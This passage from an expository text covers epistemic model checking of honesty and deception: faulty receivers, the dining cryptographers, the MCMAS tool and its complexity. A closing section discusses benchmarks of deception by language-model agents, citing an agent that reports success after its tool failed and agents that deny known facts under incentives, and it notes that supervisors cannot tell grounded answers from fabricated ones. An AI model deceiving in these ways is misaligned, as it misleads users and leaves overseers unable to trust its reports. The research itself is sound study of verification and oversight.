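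Raimondi and Lomuscio model two kinds of faulty receiver. A silent receiver may fail to acknowledge a bit it has received, while a false receiver may acknowledge a bit that never arrived. Let recack mean that the sender S has received an acknowledgement, and let κ stand for K_R(bit=0) ∨ K_R(bit=1), "the receiver knows the bit". They check two formulas:

| Formula | Silent receiver | False receiver |
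|---|---|---|
| AG(recack → K_S κ) | true | false |
| AG(recack → K̂_S^R κ) | true | true |

False acknowledgements undermine what an acknowledgement means, but silence does not. Raimondi and Lomuscio conclude from the last row that the sender keeps a form of knowledge despite the fault. The row can also be read less favourably, because with the false receiver the system can reach a state where the sender has an acknowledgement but the receiver does not know the bit. By the last row, K̂_S^R κ is also true in that state, so a trusting sender is deceived.

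The other example is the dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or their employer, the NSA, has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, but if one of them did, the other two should not learn who. Each tosses a coin that only he and one neighbour can see, so everyone sees two coins. Each then says whether his two coins show the same side or different sides, but a cryptographer who has paid says the opposite of what he sees. One of them paid if the number of "different" statements is odd, and the NSA paid if it is even.

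A payer who follows this protocol says something he knows is false. The formula AG ¬(says_a p ∧ K_a ¬p) therefore fails even though everyone behaves correctly, and nobody who knows the rules is deceived, as with bids in Liar's Dice. The colours of the local states show only whether an agent behaves correctly, not whether he speaks truthfully.

Raimondi and Lomuscio then let the first cryptographer say the opposite of what he should. If the second cryptographer has not paid and hears an odd number of "different" statements, he no longer knows that one of the others paid, because the odd number may come from a false report. He does "know" it on the assumption that both of the others followed the protocol, but this conclusion is false if the NSA paid and the first cryptographer misreported his coins. (The printed formulas comparing what he knows with and without this assumption lack a necessary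 negation sign.)

### How MCMAS checks the formulas

Users of MCMAS describe a system in a language called ISPL. For each agent, they list variables, actions, a protocol and rules for how the variables change. They then define the atoms as conditions on these variables. An atom such as says_a s therefore needs a variable that stores what the seller has said, because atoms describe states and not actions. The program proceeds as follows:

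1. It starts with the initial states and adds every state that can follow them, until it finds no new ones.
2. It marks the reachable states where each subformula is true, as in the labelling algorithm. For K_b φ, it finds the states where φ is false, adds all reachable states where b has the same local state as in one of these, and marks the rest.
3. It accepts the formula if every initial state has a mark. If not, it can often display a run as a counterexample.

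The condition in the last step creates a trap. In the car system, EF(¬s ∧ K̂_b^a s) is true at the initial states where the car is not sound, but false at the others, since a sound car stays sound. MCMAS would reject the formula, and a careless user might conclude that the seller cannot deceive anyone. It is safer to check

AG(K̂_b^a s → s),

The property "a buyer who trusts the seller is never wrong about s" fails if any run contains a lie, and the program can then show the lie.

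Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi's 2009 paper on the tool includes the operator O_a and an ISPL section for marking red states, but the grammar in the 2015 paper does not list O_a. Users can avoid both deontic operators by defining ok_a as an ordinary atom. They can then write K̂_b^a φ as K_b(ok_a → φ), and check AG(ok_a → φ) at all initial states instead of O_a φ, with the same result.

MCMAS also has operators from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ means that agent a can ensure that φ is true at some point, whatever the others do. For example, ¬s → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(¬s ∧ K̂_b^a s) means that if the car is bad, the seller can deceive a trusting buyer about it. This is true at every initial state of the car system.

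Like SMCDEL, MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. It checked the bit transmission problem in about 0.05 seconds on a computer from the early 2000s. For the muddy children formula, it took less than a second with 20 children and 13 to 17 minutes with 120, depending on how it ordered the variables in the diagrams.

The dining cryptographers problem has become a common benchmark because researchers can make it larger by adding cryptographers. Kong and Lomuscio (2017), in *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL∗K Specifications*, used it to test MCMAS∗, an extension of MCMAS.

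| Source | What the formula concerns | Cryptographers | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005 | what they learn from the statements | 8 | not reported | 9,644 s |
| Lomuscio and colleagues, 2009 | what they learn from the statements | 18 | 1.49 × 10⁷ | 2,959 s |
| Lomuscio and colleagues, 2015 | what they learn from the statements | 60 | not reported | 14 s |
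| Kong and Lomuscio, 2017 | nobody ever learns who paid | 50 | 1.94 × 10³² | 754 s |
| Kong and Lomuscio, 2017 | a payer who may break the protocol | 50 | 3.25 × 10⁶² | 1,043 s |

The machines and exact models differ, so the table is not a fair comparison between versions. It does show that the number of states alone is a poor predictor of the time taken. The cryptographers all follow the same simple rules, which suits decision diagrams.

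The formulas for honesty belong to CTLK, which combines K with the branching-time logic CTL. In CTL, every G or F comes directly after an A or E. CTL∗K removes this restriction, so a formula can place several conditions on the same run. For example, the formula for withholding information until a deadline can be written directly in CTL∗K.

The last row of the table uses this freedom. The cryptographers repeat the protocol forever, and the payer may follow it or break it each time. The formula means that as long as nobody else knows she paid, there is a run on which she both follows and breaks the protocol infinitely often and nobody else ever finds out. The formula is true, partly because the others do not remember earlier announcements.

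Kong and Lomuscio add that the payer's two neighbours could identify her by pooling what they know, since together they see both of her coins. This happens the first time she follows the protocol, because only then does her statement contradict the coins. Kong and Lomuscio say that it happens at her first lie, but they treat that lie as a break with the protocol, when a payer who breaks the protocol is telling the truth.

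The theoretical complexity of checking depends on the logic and the form of the input. If the input lists every state, the problem is P-complete for CTLK and PSPACE-complete for CTL∗K. Kong and Lomuscio's algorithm for CTL∗K takes time exponential only in the length of the formula, and formulas are usually short. An ISPL file describes the system compactly instead of listing its states, and Lomuscio and colleagues report that checking such descriptions is PSPACE-complete even for CTLK with O_a. With the ATL operators, it is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

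### Language-model agents

Some artificial agents fit these methods well because their programmers wrote down what they believe. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) program a deceiver, Donald, and a questioner, Ivan. Donald's beliefs are entries in his program, so we can check there whether he believes ψ. He also has a list of Ivan's beliefs and a rule that Ivan believes what he is told. He uses this model of Ivan to search for an answer that leads to the false conclusion he wants. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying his estimate of Ivan's trust by his confidence in the model. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.48, which is enough for a "reckless" Donald, who needs 0.25, but not for a "cautious" one, who needs 0.75.

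A language model has no such entries. Suppose an agent built on a language model sells cars online and writes "the car is sound" (s). The formulas AG(says_a s → K_a s) and AG ¬(says_a s ∧ K_a ¬s) have no truth value for this agent until someone decides what its local states are, or what else counts as its belief, and which of its messages count as saying s.

The local state could be the text in the model's context, including earlier messages and tool output. The benchmark *DecepEval* (2026) comes close to this. For behavior to count as deception, it requires a discrepancy between what an agent expresses or does and either the information available to the agent or the actual state of its environment. One of its examples is an agent whose tool fails. If the error message is in the agent's context and appears only when the tool has failed, the agent knows about the failure in the sense of interpreted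 systems. If it then reports success, it is lying according to the formula. A discrepancy with the environment alone would also cover agents that could not have known better, although *DecepEval* also requires that the agent be pursuing an objective.

This choice works less well for what a model has learned in training. If Paris is the capital of France on every run, then every agent knows it under K_a, even an agent whose local state never changes. To represent an agent that might not know it, the modeller has to add runs on which Paris is not the capital, and there is no obvious rule for which runs to add.

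Researchers can also test what a model believes by asking it. According to *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the MASK benchmark compares a model's answers under pressure with beliefs elicited from it, but only in single exchanges. The paper first verifies that an agent knows a fact, then gives it an incentive to deny the fact in a conversation of several turns. The Bullshit Index instead measures belief by the probability of an answer. Each method could supply an atom such as "a believes s" for a formula like AG ¬(says_a s ∧ believes_a ¬s). But the atom would record only a test result, without the arrows between possible states that would determine what the agent believes about the buyer's beliefs, which a half-truth requires.

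No known work from 2025 or 2026 checks a formula with K_a or B_a over all runs of a language-model agent. The method is still used elsewhere. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies it to computers that must agree on a value even though some may fail.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal logic is the dominant specification language for language-model agents. One system it covers, AgentVerify, treats the language model as an oracle with unpredictable answers inside a finite-state machine and checks CTL formulas about the whole system. Adding the knowledge operator K to these formulas would be easy. But if the oracle can return any message, some run contains a lie unless the surrounding program blocks it, so the check would test that program and not the model's honesty.

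The survey also describes PCTL, a logic with probabilities, as a better match for systems that behave randomly. One could require that, with a probability of at least 0.99, the agent never says s without knowing s. Someone would have to supply the probabilities, which could change with every new version of the model.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) considers agents that bargain with each other, much as in the car sale. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had applied the model checking of multi-agent systems to verify that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Their software instead checks concrete conditions on each message while the agents are running. This takes much less computation than exploring every run, but it covers only the runs that take place.

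A different approach is to prove that some things cannot be verified. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) call a model epistemically honest if it almost always answers correctly when a question has a correct answer and almost always abstains when it doesn't. Their example is a question about a study by a Dr. Yamamoto that exists in one world but not in another. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to answer correctly with probability at least 1 − ε and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. For any ε below 0.5, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the model cannot be honest in both.

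Mason and Anand's proof is correct, but it depends on a demanding definition of honesty. They prove that a model cannot answer every answerable question without the information needed to recognise which questions are answerable. In an interpreted system, the model has the same local state in both worlds, so it does not know what the study concluded. The formula AG(says_a p → K_a p) requires only that the model never assert what it does not know, and the model can satisfy this in both worlds by staying silent.

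Their point about supervisors carries over more directly. If a supervisor sees only the text of an answer, and a model could produce the same text with evidence or by making things up, then the supervisor's local state is the same in both cases, so the supervisor does not know whether the answer has any basis. Mason and Anand propose also showing the supervisor the model's uncertainty about each token it produced. In their tests, this signal separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That helps a supervisor decide which answers to check first, but it does not give the supervisor knowledge in the sense of K, which fails if there is a single reachable exception.
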